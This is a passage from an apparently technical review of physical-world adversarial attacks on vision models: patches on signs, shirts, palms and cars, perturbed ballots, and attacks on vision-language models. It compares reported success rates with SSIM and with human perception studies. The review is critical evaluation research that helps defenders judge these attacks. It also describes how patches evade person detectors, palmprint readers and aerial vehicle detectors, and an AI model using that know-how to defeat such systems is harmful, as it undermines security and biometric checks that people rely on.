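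The sticker has an advantage over printed pictures. A smaller printed dot produces a fainter smudge of the same size, so the lens rules out fine detail from the start. The optimiser can therefore use only broad patterns, and these stay the same size in the photograph however far away the object is. Li and colleagues call the smudges inconspicuous and think most people would take them for dust. They don't report SSIM between clean and attacked photographs, although their pairs of photographs from a fixed camera would have been ideal for it.

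### Edge patches on traffic signs

Studies that print the attack usually still measure similarity on the digital files. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch that forms a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign and leaves the number or symbol in the middle uncovered. A network generates the ring, and several penalties keep its colours and texture close to the sign's. The training averages over random rotation, scale, brightness and contrast, as in EOT.

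They compared the files from their attack with those from three others on ResNet-18.

| Attack | Mean SSIM | Digital success |
|---|---|---|
| Google AP, a square patch | 0.959 | lowest |
| Edge patch | 0.929 | similar to the two below |
| ShadowAttack | 0.818 | similar |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.783 | similar |

The square patch had the highest SSIM and the least success, which fits the expected trade-off. The other three don't fit it, because their success was roughly equal even though their SSIM scores ranged from 0.783 to 0.929.

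Much of the edge patch's high score comes from its small size. The ring covers less than a tenth of the picture, and every window that doesn't touch it scores 1. If 30 per cent of the windows touched the ring, they would have to average only about 0.76 to give 0.929 overall. The square patch benefits in the same way, since it covers only 3.5 per cent of the picture. The colour penalty is also fairly loose. It applies only when the patch's average colour differs from the surrounding colour by a ΔE of more than 12, though a difference of 10 or more is clearly noticeable on the scale cited by Ji and colleagues. They leave tests with human viewers to future work.

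The researchers printed only the edge patch attack, putting the altered signs on A4 paper and photographing them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and 15 degrees to either side. The attack fooled the model it was built for, a small traffic-sign network called GTSRB-CNN, in 78.3 per cent of photographs, and three other models in 43.3 to 51.7 per cent. The study had a better control than most of those above. All four models had correctly classified photographs of the unaltered signs, so the printer and camera alone can't have caused these errors.

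However, Ji and colleagues printed the pictures that had transferred best to other models, not a random sample. Attacks selected this way fooled GTSRB-CNN nearly every time as digital files, so printing and photographing probably undid about a fifth of them. Success also fell with distance, which the researchers attributed partly to the small size of the prints.

This work reports a high SSIM and a high success rate after printing, but showing how the two are related would require printing the other three attacks too. Projected gradient descent, which had the lowest SSIM and was not trained for changing views, might well have done worst once printed.

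### Printed attacks with a score for each

*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) comes closer because it tests several attacks in photographs taken from 10, 15 and 20 centimetres and at angles of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Two of the attacks, C/P Attack and TPA, use visible patches.

| Attack | SSIM of the files | LPIPS | Success as distance and angle changed |
|---|---|---|---|
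| C/P Attack | 0.56 | 0.59 | changed little |
| TPA | 0.68 | 0.36 | changed little |
| CleanSheet | 0.77 | 0.25 | fell considerably |

The two attacks with the lowest SSIM were the steadier ones, as the trade-off predicts. But an attack that rarely works from any position is also steady, and with only three attacks of different kinds, the order could be a coincidence. The paper's own attack was the most robust in its tests, but at 45 degrees it produced the wanted label only 22 per cent of the time on models it had not been built against.

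The largest comparison, by Kamal and colleagues, uses the ballots. They computed the SSIM between each perturbation as a file and the same perturbation after printing and scanning, and averaged it over 1,000 examples and four models. This measures only how faithfully the printer and scanner reproduced the change, unlike a score for the whole picture. They ran each attack at a strength that a panel of election-security experts had judged unnoticeable on paper. They tested ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and three sparse attacks, which limit how many pixels may change. The error rates below are averages over the four models.

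| Attack | SSIM of printed and digital perturbation | Bubbles misread after printing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (one pixel) | 0.481 | 0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.474 | 25% |
| Sparse, weighted by local texture | 0.455 | 2% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.442 | 22% |
| ℓ1 | 0.415 | 30% |
| Sparse, with a limit on each pixel | 0.250 | 3% |

The perturbation with the highest SSIM after camera capture fooled no model, and the most successful attack had the second-lowest SSIM. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between SSIM and success is about −0.4, but chance could easily produce a correlation that strong with so few attacks.

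The one-pixel attack had already failed on nearly every digital file, so it is not surprising that it also failed when the printer reproduced it accurately. But SSIM still doesn't predict success when the three sparse attacks are left out. Among the other three, the ℓ1 attack has the lowest SSIM score and succeeds most often, while the ℓ2 attack has the highest score and the second-highest success rate. The printed pages were also captured with a document scanner and aligned in software, so using a camera could change the order.

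### From averages to single pictures

All of these comparisons are between an average score and a success rate. A limited search of preprints found no study that compares each printed picture's SSIM with whether that picture still fooled the model after capture. Such a study may exist, and the data needed for one almost certainly exist, since Kamal and colleagues have both digital and scanned versions of their ballot examples, and Huang and Ling have published their dataset and results.

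Averages can't replace this test, because the relationship may be reversed for individual pictures. SPAA keeps strengthening a pattern until the simulated classifier is confident enough. A difficult scene therefore gets a larger change, which lowers its SSIM, and the attack may still fail in reality. An invented example with equal numbers of easy and difficult scenes at two floors shows the effect.

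| Floor | Easy scenes | Difficult scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SSIM 0.95, 80% succeed | SSIM 0.90, 20% succeed | SSIM 0.925, 50% succeed |
| 9 | SSIM 0.90, 95% succeed | SSIM 0.85, 45% succeed | SSIM 0.875, 70% succeed |

In the averages, success rises as SSIM falls, but at either floor, the pictures with higher SSIM are more likely to succeed. Someone who relied on the averages to choose finished attacks with low SSIM would therefore pick those less likely to succeed. A fair test would follow the same scene and target label through several strengths and report the result for each attack separately.

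## Adversarial patches that anyone can see

Ji and colleagues coloured their edge patch to blend in with the traffic sign, but most patch designers don't camouflage theirs. They print a bold pattern and put it on a shirt, a car roof or the palm of a hand, where anyone can see it. SSIM is especially misleading for these attacks, because an obvious change can leave the whole picture's score close to 1.

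### What the attacker gains by giving up faintness

A patch gives up faintness in exchange for a free choice of colours within one area. The attacker looks for the pattern P that solves

$$\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;t\big((1-M)\odot x+M\odot P\big),\;y\big)\Big].$$

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The average runs over random views t, as in EOT, and over many pictures x, so a single pattern has to work on all of them. This formula contains no ε, unlike the one for a faint attack.

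Under the linear account of adversarial examples, if the weights were about equal, a patch covering 5 per cent of a picture would have to change each of its pixels by 160 steps to match a change of 8 steps everywhere. A mid-grey pixel can change by only 128, so a patch on a mid-grey area would fall short. The patch's advantage comes after printing, because strong contrast across a broad block should survive much better than a faint change.

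A patch also replaces whatever was behind it, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, but the pattern has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained each patch on 1,324 photographs of people and tested it on other photographs.

### From glasses frames to person detectors

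In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled several face-recognition systems with a pattern confined to the frames of a pair of glasses, as Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Sharif's group kept the colours printable and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Eykholt's group and many other patch designers later used such a penalty too.

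In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues made a patch that didn't have to be attached to a particular object. According to Du and colleagues, it could be used to attack any scene, worked under a variety of transformations, and could make a classifier give any label the attacker chose, even when the patch lay beside the object. This makes sense, since the patch only has to influence the classifier more than the real object does.

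In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues hid people from the object detector YOLOv2 with a printed piece of cardboard that each person held in front of their body. Such attacks transferred poorly to the next version, YOLOv3. Later designers put the patterns on T-shirts and simulated how cloth wrinkles.

The cardboard design still works against newer detectors, at least digitally. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested it on photographs of pedestrians. They set each detector's average precision on the unaltered photographs at 100 per cent. With the patch added, it fell to 5.7 per cent for YOLOv2, 15.8 per cent for YOLOv9 and 39.4 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

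### Why a patch can have a high SSIM

Suppose a patch covers 5 per cent of a picture, SSIM inside it is 0.1, and the rest of the picture is unchanged. The mean is

$$0.05\times0.1+0.95\times1=0.955.$$

The checkerboard in the worked example changed every pixel by 8 steps and scored 0.93 on a textured picture. By mean SSIM, the patch is the smaller change, but PSNR reverses the order. If a typical pixel in the patch changes by 80 steps, the PSNR of the whole picture is 23.1 decibels, compared with 30.1 for the checkerboard. PSNR squares each difference, so large changes count heavily, whereas SSIM rarely falls far below 0 in any window, however large the change.

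Windows that straddle the edge of the patch can lower the mean a little further. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a square patch of this size is 50 pixels wide, and about 7 per cent of the standard 11 by 11 windows touch it. If all of those windows scored 0.1, the mean would be about 0.935, still slightly above the checkerboard's.

The mean SSIM also depends on how much of the picture the patch fills. From twice as far away, the patch fills a quarter as much of the picture, and the mean rises to 0.989 if the local score stays at 0.1. The score between photographs with and without the patch would therefore rise with distance, and patches often fail at a distance. Whole-picture SSIM could then seem to predict survival only because it depends on the patch's apparent size.

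Scoring only the patch area removes this dilution, but an ineffective patch can then score as low as an effective one. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pasted plain, random and optimised patches into photographs and averaged the results of three detectors. The SSIM values in the table come from applying the formula to the textured grey picture, not to their photographs.

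| Patch | SSIM in the patch area | Detectors' average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.13 | 54.2% |
| Plain white | 0.10 | 50.5% |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 56.3% |
| Optimised | about 0.01 if strongly patterned | 28.3% |

Random noise would have almost the same local score as a strongly patterned attack, even though the noise did the least damage and the attack did the most.

It is also not always clear which image to use as the reference. For a sticker on a road sign, the obvious choice is the same sign without the sticker. For a patterned shirt, the reference could show the same person in a plain shirt or in one with an ordinary logo, and the same patch would score differently against each. Two ordinary logos could score close to 0 against each other without either looking odd, so a low local SSIM for a new object in a scene shows only that the object differs from what the reference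 has in its place.

*CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SSIM when designing patches to fool palmprint readers. Its optimiser penalises lower SSIM and larger pixel differences between the palm with and without the patch. In digital tests, raising the weight of this penalty improved the attack up to a point, after which its success fell unevenly.

Liu and colleagues also compared a square patch with a cross of nearly the same area, about 4 per cent of the picture. The cross has a longer edge, so more SSIM windows touch it, and its mean score would probably be slightly lower. On their own palm pictures, the cross caused a wrong identification 93 per cent of the time on average over seven models, and the square 81 per cent. They attribute the difference to the cross interrupting more of the long lines that palmprint readers use, an explanation unrelated to SSIM.

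### What counts as a successful attack

Patch studies from 2026 use the word "physical" for different tests. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck printed patches on seven objects and counted the photographs in which a classifier gave the label they wanted. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report how much a detector's confidence fell in pictures taken from above when patches were placed on or around cars.

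| Study | Target | Distance | Images | Measure of physical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang | signs, a laptop, stationery | under 1 m to over 3 m | about 2,100 | photographs with the intended label |
| Yan and colleagues | pedestrians | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 20 trials per distance and angle | trials in which the attack worked |
| Liu and colleagues | palms | about 25–30 cm | 400 | people for whom any of 20 photographs worked |
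| Woo and Lee | cars from above | 40 and 60 m | 7,351 video frames | average confidence with and without the patch |
| Zhu and colleagues | vehicles and people | not reported | not reported | example pictures |
| Liang and colleagues | people | no camera test | none | none |

A patch's reported success depends on how success is measured. Suppose a detector normally finds a person with a confidence of 0.9, and anything below 0.5 counts as a miss. In 20 photographs of the person wearing a patch, the confidence falls to 0.2 in four and to 0.7 in the other sixteen. The attack succeeds in 20 per cent of the photographs, while average confidence falls by 33 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.6. If one miss in 20 photographs is enough to count the attack as successful on a person, the success rate across a group of such people could be 100 per cent.

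The palmprint study uses this last definition. The researchers photographed ten people 20 times each for each type of attack, using a black and white patch in half the photographs and coloured versions in the other half. They report high success at causing any wrong identification and lower success at producing a chosen identity. If the photographs were independent, a patch that worked in only 11 per cent of them would succeed at least once for 90 per cent of people, and an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent per photograph would produce an apparent success rate of 18 per cent without any attack.

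An attacker trying to get through a door as someone else may well need only one success. But if the reader locked after three attempts, a patch that worked 11 per cent of the time would get the attacker in only 29 per cent of the time. The study's digital rates count single pictures, so they can't be compared directly with its physical ones. The digital attack also uses a network that moves, turns and rescales the patch to suit each palm. In one set of tests, adding this network alone raised success against one palmprint model from 36 to 90 per cent. Someone sticking a printed patch on a hand could presumably imitate those adjustments only roughly.

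Liang and colleagues didn't print their patches. In their paper, "physical" "represents the threat model rather than the evaluation medium". But they did control for the effect of covering part of a person, by measuring success only on pictures in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. Suppose the grey patch hides 20 people out of 100, and the optimised patch hides those 20 and 40 others. The usual success rate is 60 per cent, but theirs is 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent.

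The attack's success rate still depends on how accurate the model's box must be. Usually, the overlap between the model's box and the true box must be at least half of the total area they cover. By this rule, the attack succeeded on 20.1 per cent of pictures for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. When the researchers required nine tenths instead, the rate rose to 95.6 per cent. The model still drew a box every time, but few of its boxes were that accurate.

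### Distance and viewing angle

Yuan and Zhang provide the most detailed physical results. For each of their seven objects, they also built a 3D model of the scene from photographs, added the patch digitally, and rendered the scene from the estimated camera position of each real photograph. As a simpler comparison, they warped a flat patch to match the view and pasted it on. The table shows how often the classifier, a vision transformer, gave the intended label.

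| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Patch in the 3D scene | Flat patch pasted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
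| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The patches worked less often from farther away, which is the clearest physical pattern in any of these studies. They worked in 49 to 67 per cent of photographs taken from 1 to 3 metres, and in 20 to 25 per cent of those taken from 3 metres or more. This fits the idea that a patch needs to appear large enough in the photograph, though the evidence comes from one classifier and seven objects.

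The effect of angle is harder to interpret. Within a metre, success fell from 62.6 per cent to almost nothing as the view became steeper, but at 1 to 3 metres the steepest views had the highest success of all. The groups may contain different mixes of objects, which could explain part of the pattern. A fair test would compare the same object at every distance and angle.

Yuan and Zhang describe the rendered and real results as 99.30 per cent consistent. This figure compares only the overall success rates, 46.0 and 45.3 per cent, which could match even if the rendered patch and the print worked from different angles. Beyond 3 metres, the rendering overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. It was still much more reliable than the flat patch, which appeared to work in 60 per cent of close, steep views where the real print almost never did.

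They then used rendered scenes to test which design choices matter. Patches optimised without random views almost never worked away from their starting view. Randomly varying the angle, position and scale during optimisation produced most of the improvement, while blur, noise and compression alone produced almost none. Larger patches generally worked more often but still failed from some distances and angles.

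Limiting the overall size of the pixel changes barely affected where the patches worked, and restricting the patches to printable colours made little difference either. But nobody printed the patches in this comparison, so halftoning and ink could not degrade the weaker patterns, and the colour result is unsurprising. If the result for size also held for printed patches, the strength of the change would be a poor predictor of survival.

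The pedestrian tests suggest that a patch doesn't always work better when it appears larger to the camera. Yan and colleagues had people wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square and turn up to 30 degrees to either side. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at half a metre, and most consistently from straight ahead. At half a metre, the body may not fit in the frame, which would make the image quite different from those used to design the patch. The test conditions were also mild, since turning a flat patch by 30 degrees narrows it by only 13 per cent and many surveillance cameras are much farther away than 1.5 metres.

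The physical evidence for driving is weaker. Zhu and colleagues photographed printed pictures that already contained patches, and they also placed printed patches in real indoor and outdoor scenes. They write that the attack had high success rates but give only examples, not the rates themselves, so we can't tell from their tests what predicts survival.

### Position and light

Woo and Lee compare a patch on a car's roof with three strips on the ground around the car. The roof patch measures about 119 by 84 centimetres, and each strip is 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 86 per cent on average and the roof patch by 73 per cent, but the roof patch generally did better in the physical tests. The table shows average confidence with the patch as a fraction of average confidence without it, so lower values mean a stronger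 attack.

| Site | Patch | Conditions | Remaining confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, from 40 m | Roof | parked, sun | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Street, from 40 m | Roof | parked, shade | 0.26 and 0.20 |
| Street, from 40 m | Roof | moving, sun and shade | 0.34 and 0.29 |
| Street, from 40 m | Strips | parked, sun | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, from 60 m | Roof | parked, sun | 0.51 and 0.75 |
| Car park, from 60 m | Roof | parked, shade | 0.21 |

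Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors and changes of view disturb the strips. The strips are also narrow, so blur may damage them more. But the strips' lead in the digital tests depends on the measure. The roof patch was slightly stronger even before printing when judged by the detector's average precision, which fell from 56.2 per cent to 6.0 with the roof patch and 7.5 with the strips. A random pattern on the roof reduced average precision to 20.0 per cent, so covering the car caused much of the drop. The physical results include no random pattern for comparison.

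Light made little difference in the street. In the car park, the roof patch worked much better in shade, perhaps because sunlight reflected off the coated paper, but the cars also differed. The tests covered too few cars and sites to show how much light matters. The recordings probably come from a 2021 study by Du and colleagues, which Woo and Lee cite in their table of physical results and which used the same heights and patch sizes in the same kinds of location.

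### The model behind the camera

Success rates in these studies differ most between models, though most of this evidence is digital. When Liang and colleagues made a separate patch for each of eleven models, success rates ranged from 9.2 to 78.3 per cent. On the same collection of palms, the palmprint attack produced the chosen identity on every picture for one model and on none for another.

The wording of a request can change how often a patch fools a model. Liang and colleagues designed a patch for one request, and with that request the vision-language model MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2 per cent of pictures. With a slightly different request to locate the person, it failed on 42.7 per cent. The patch was the same in both cases, so no score computed from the images could have predicted the change.

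Liang and colleagues' study does include 41 photographs of people wearing shirts printed with patches that other researchers had designed to fool older detectors. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, all eleven models found at least 95 per cent of the people in these pictures. They conclude that the old patterns have no effect on the newer models. They don't report how the older detectors performed on the same photographs, so some of the shirts may never have worked well in print.

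## What people notice, compared with similarity scores

People can obviously see a bold patch on a shirt, so no viewer test is needed. For faint changes, many papers treat a small measured difference as enough to show that people won't notice. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) questioned this for three pixel distances: the number of pixels that change, the Euclidean distance, and the largest single change, which an epsilon bound limits. They asked whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

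Two pictures can look alike even when their colour values differ greatly. In one example, researchers slightly shifted and rotated small pictures of a dog and a horse. The pictures look much the same as before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each changed, and at least one value moved by 87 per cent of the full range.

Three online studies, one for each distance measure, tested with 399 people whether a small distance is enough to make two pictures look alike. Each person chose the best of ten labels for each of 25 small pictures. One group saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw pictures altered within similar limits but designed to mislead people as well as the model. If separate groups disagree about what the original and the altered picture show, the two can't look alike. In the study of handwritten digits, changing about 4 per cent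 of the pixels, roughly 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3 per cent.

This method detects only drastic changes, since people can label a picture correctly and still see that someone has altered it. Sharif and colleagues also stress that their result shows only that the usual limits allow visible changes, not that earlier adversarial examples contained them.

The same two questions apply to SSIM, which also compares pixels at matching positions. Suppose that in the textured grey picture from the worked example, pixels one place apart have a correlation of 0.5, as they might in a photograph of gravel. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel leaves its mean and variance almost unchanged but halves the covariance with the original, from 400 to 200:

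$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\times200+58.5}{400+400+58.5}\approx0.53.$$

Few people would notice such a shift unless they could flick between the two versions. A one-degree rotation has a similar effect away from the centre, because it moves a pixel 100 pixels out by almost two pixels. The same happens with real pictures, as in the two-pixel crop that gave an SSIM of 0.696. So two pictures can look the same without a high SSIM.

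### When viewers can check the original

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether SSIM and several other measures match what people notice. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change to it until they could just see a difference. They could go back to the original at any time, but nobody told them what sort of change to expect. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

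The table shows the size, in steps out of 255, at which the median viewer noticed each change. The figures for the two attacks are typical changes per colour value, calculated from the distances in the paper.

| Picture | Change | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values at random positions | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Cat | block of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | block of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
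| Macaw | every value, moved towards mid-grey | 8 to 9 |
| Macaw | projected gradient descent | 2 |
| Panda | one-step attack | 4 |

The first two rows alter the same number of values, but people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also criticizes pixel distances for treating all pixels alike when some, such as those on edges, matter more to people. Mean SSIM has a similar weakness because it weights every window equally, regardless of where people look.

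The small block on the cat shows that a high SSIM isn't sufficient for a change to go unnoticed either. The photographs were 299 pixels square, so fewer than 0.5% of the standard 11 by 11 windows touch a block of that size. Even if all of those windows had the lowest possible score, −1, the mean would be above 0.99, yet half of the viewers had noticed the block by the time it reached 35 steps.

PSNR is no better at predicting what people notice. Each of the two macaw pictures was changed just enough for the median viewer to see a difference, but their PSNRs differ by about 12 decibels.

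Sen and colleagues concluded that neither SSIM nor any of the pixel distances fits human perception. The closest match, ahead of SSIM, came from a distance that adds up the cube of each pixel's change and takes no account of image structure.

The thresholds for the two attacks are well below the bounds of 8 and 16 that papers often call imperceptible. However, small changes are much easier to see when people can switch back and forth between the original and the altered image. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original.

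### Pictures judged on their own

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether viewers could spot pictures altered by M-Attack-V2, their attack on vision-language models, without seeing the originals for comparison. Viewers saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one as altered or clean. The results are averages over ten groups of viewers.

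| ε | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | All pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 16 | 42% | 2% | 70% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58 per cent of the altered pictures passed as clean at ε = 16 even though the viewers were looking for changes. That is a good result for an attacker, but viewers could still detect some of the changes. They flagged altered pictures about 4 times as often as clean ones at ε = 8, and 21 times as often at ε = 16. If the changes had been imperceptible, viewers would have flagged both kinds equally often and labelled about half of all pictures correctly.

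A second test compared four attacks, all at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20, although all 40 were. The table adds the average change per colour value, and the SSIM each attack would have on the textured grey picture if its perturbation were even and uncorrelated with the picture.

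| Attack | Pictures flagged | Average change | Estimated SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 steps | 0.80 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 steps | 0.79 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 steps | 0.87 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 steps | 0.91 |

Because everyone had to pick half of the pictures, the four shares must average 50 per cent however visible the changes are. The 30 per cent for M-Attack is therefore not a detection rate, and it can't be compared with the 42 per cent in the first test. The ranking is still informative, because people found one attack far more obvious than the others even though all four had the same epsilon bound.

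People flagged AnyAttack more often partly because it used more of the permitted change than the two versions of M-Attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because SSA-CWA changed the pictures slightly more than AnyAttack and people flagged it much less often. SSIM would probably have separated the two M-Attack versions from the other two attacks, but it would have given AnyAttack and SSA-CWA nearly the same score.

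### Fifteen scores against people's ratings

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 346 people to test six unrestricted attacks. These attacks can change pixel values by any amount but are meant to keep the picture looking natural. Three recolour the picture and three alter it with an image generator. All six are digital, and the study involved no printing.

Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and show that they could tell edited pictures from unedited ones. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw one picture at a time, without the original for comparison. Each attack had its own group of participants.

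| Attack | Method | Model fooled | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | image generator | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemAdv | recolouring | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | image generator | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | image generator | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | recolouring | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | recolouring | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted altered and real pictures as practically equivalent if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest gap was 1.1, so none of the attacks came close, although earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. This may be partly because the attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, so they probably had to change the pictures more than they would against an ordinary network.

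The researchers then compared people's rankings of the pictures from each attack with the rankings given by 15 automatic scores, which compare an altered picture with its original. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship. TOPIQ, the most consistent score, rarely had a correlation above 0.3. Its highest was 0.459, on the SemAdv pictures, where SSIM had the lowest of the 15, at 0.071.

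Some of these low correlations may reflect noisy ratings rather than bad scores. For NCF, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings for 1,839 pictures, fewer than two per picture. No score could closely match averages that depend so much on who saw each picture. But the SemAdv pictures had almost nine ratings each, and TOPIQ's correlation of 0.459 shows that a score could partly predict them. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain SSIM's result on SemAdv, though this is only one attack.

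LPIPS is the usual alternative to SSIM. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites evidence that it matches human judgement better, but an optimiser can exploit its errors too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes pairs of pictures that LPIPS rates as close although they look different to people, and pairs it rates as far apart although they look nearly the same. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people can't see often reverse which of two pictures a metric rates as closer to a third. An attack that optimises a similarity score may therefore be exploiting the metric's errors, so a good score is weaker evidence that people won't notice the change than it would be for ordinary blur or compression.

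### Changes of colour

SemAdv shifts a picture's hue and saturation but not its third component, which is roughly brightness. A car could turn from red to green and keep most of its light and dark pattern. This may explain why SSIM did so badly on SemAdv, since software often computes SSIM on lightness only.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, alter personal photographs so that AI systems can't easily turn them into fake videos. One part of their method converts the photograph to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, then changes only the two colour channels (green to red and blue to yellow). They claim that people notice these changes less and that the changes hold up better under blurring and JPEG compression. The method is digital, so the claim doesn't extend to printed photographs.

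If they are right about what people notice, SSIM scores for these changes could be too low or too high, depending on how the software handles colour. Suppose a fine pattern raises red by 10 and lowers green by about 5 at one pixel, then does the reverse at the next. With the usual weights for red, green and blue, lightness stays the same, so SSIM computed on lightness is 1. If the software instead computes SSIM on each colour channel and averages the results, the score would be about 0.96 where each channel has a variance of 400, and about 0.69 on a flat area.

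People's ratings of SemAdv show that leaving brightness unchanged isn't enough to hide a change, so the size of the colour shift must also matter. Some researchers measure that shift with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

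The projector attacks described earlier had average colour differences of 2.4 to 4.8. If the same scale applies, someone comparing the two photographs would have seen even the faintest attack at a glance. But an average over a whole photograph is only a rough guide, because a strong change in one place can produce the same average as a weak change everywhere.

### How natural an altered car looks

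Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 papers on attacks on physical objects. Twenty of the papers called their attack natural or stealthy, but 11 of those had no experiment to support the claim, and only 5 had tested it with people. (This is not the Li who led the work on camera stickers.)

The PAN study covers five attacks that put patterns on vehicles. The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to render seven versions: cars with each of the five attacks, clean cars, and cars with harmless painted designs. They rendered each version from 8 pitch angles, 4 yaw angles and 3 distances, in 2 kinds of light and against 2 backgrounds, for a total of 2,688 images. The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each assigned image for 2.5 seconds and rated how natural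 it looked from 1 to 5. Every image received at least ten ratings.

Clean cars averaged 3.93 out of 5 for naturalness, perhaps because the simulator's images look somewhat artificial. The attacks looked clearly less natural in the same simulator, and the highest-scoring one, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. Two of the others, AdvCam and DAS, came from papers that had presented them as more natural than their rivals.

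People also gave higher ratings when the car was farther away, when the light was brighter, at a pitch of 0 degrees and at a yaw of 90 degrees. Changing the viewing conditions could raise ratings by up to 35 per cent, although the background made no significant difference. The conditions also changed the ranking of the attacks. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from two of the four yaw angles. Testing naturalness from a single viewpoint could therefore unintentionally favour a paper's own attack.

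Li and colleagues did not base their assessment on scores such as SSIM because these need an exact reference image, which is hard to get outdoors. Someone would have to photograph the same car without the pattern, from the same spot and in the same light. Traffic, shadows or a slight camera movement would lower the score even if the car hadn't changed.

Li and colleagues also compared several reference-based scores with people's ratings. SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the ratings of the simulated images and 0.36 with those of a further 504 real photographs. The correlation for LPIPS changed sign, from 0.11 on the simulated images to −0.27 on the photographs. SSIM was the best of the existing scores on the simulated images, but Li and colleagues advise against using either score to judge the naturalness of physical attacks. A network they trained on the PAN ratings reached 0.75 on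 the simulated images but only 0.43 on the photographs.

SSIM did much better here than on SemAdv, but distance may explain some of its success. As with a patch, the mean SSIM rises when the car is farther away, and people also rated distant cars as more natural. SSIM and the ratings would therefore rise together even if SSIM didn't help distinguish natural patterns from unnatural ones at the same distance. Calculating the correlation separately for each distance would test this.

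Patches are harder for people to notice from farther away, but they also tend to work less well against the model. A naturalness rating and a success rate should therefore be considered together only if they come from the same viewpoints.

### Invisible, unnoticed or unsuspicious

These studies asked people different questions. A change is invisible if people can't detect it even when they look for it with the original at hand. Sen and colleagues tested something close to this. A change is unnoticed if people could see it but don't because they are busy with something else. It is unsuspicious if people see it and think nothing of it, like an old sticker on a lamp post.

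When a test includes the original image, SSIM is at least based on the same comparison. Someone who uses *Anti-I2V* to protect a family photograph has the original and wants the protected copy to look just as good, so the changes need to be invisible. Invisibility matters much less for a road sign, because drivers and pedestrians don't have the unaltered sign to compare it with.

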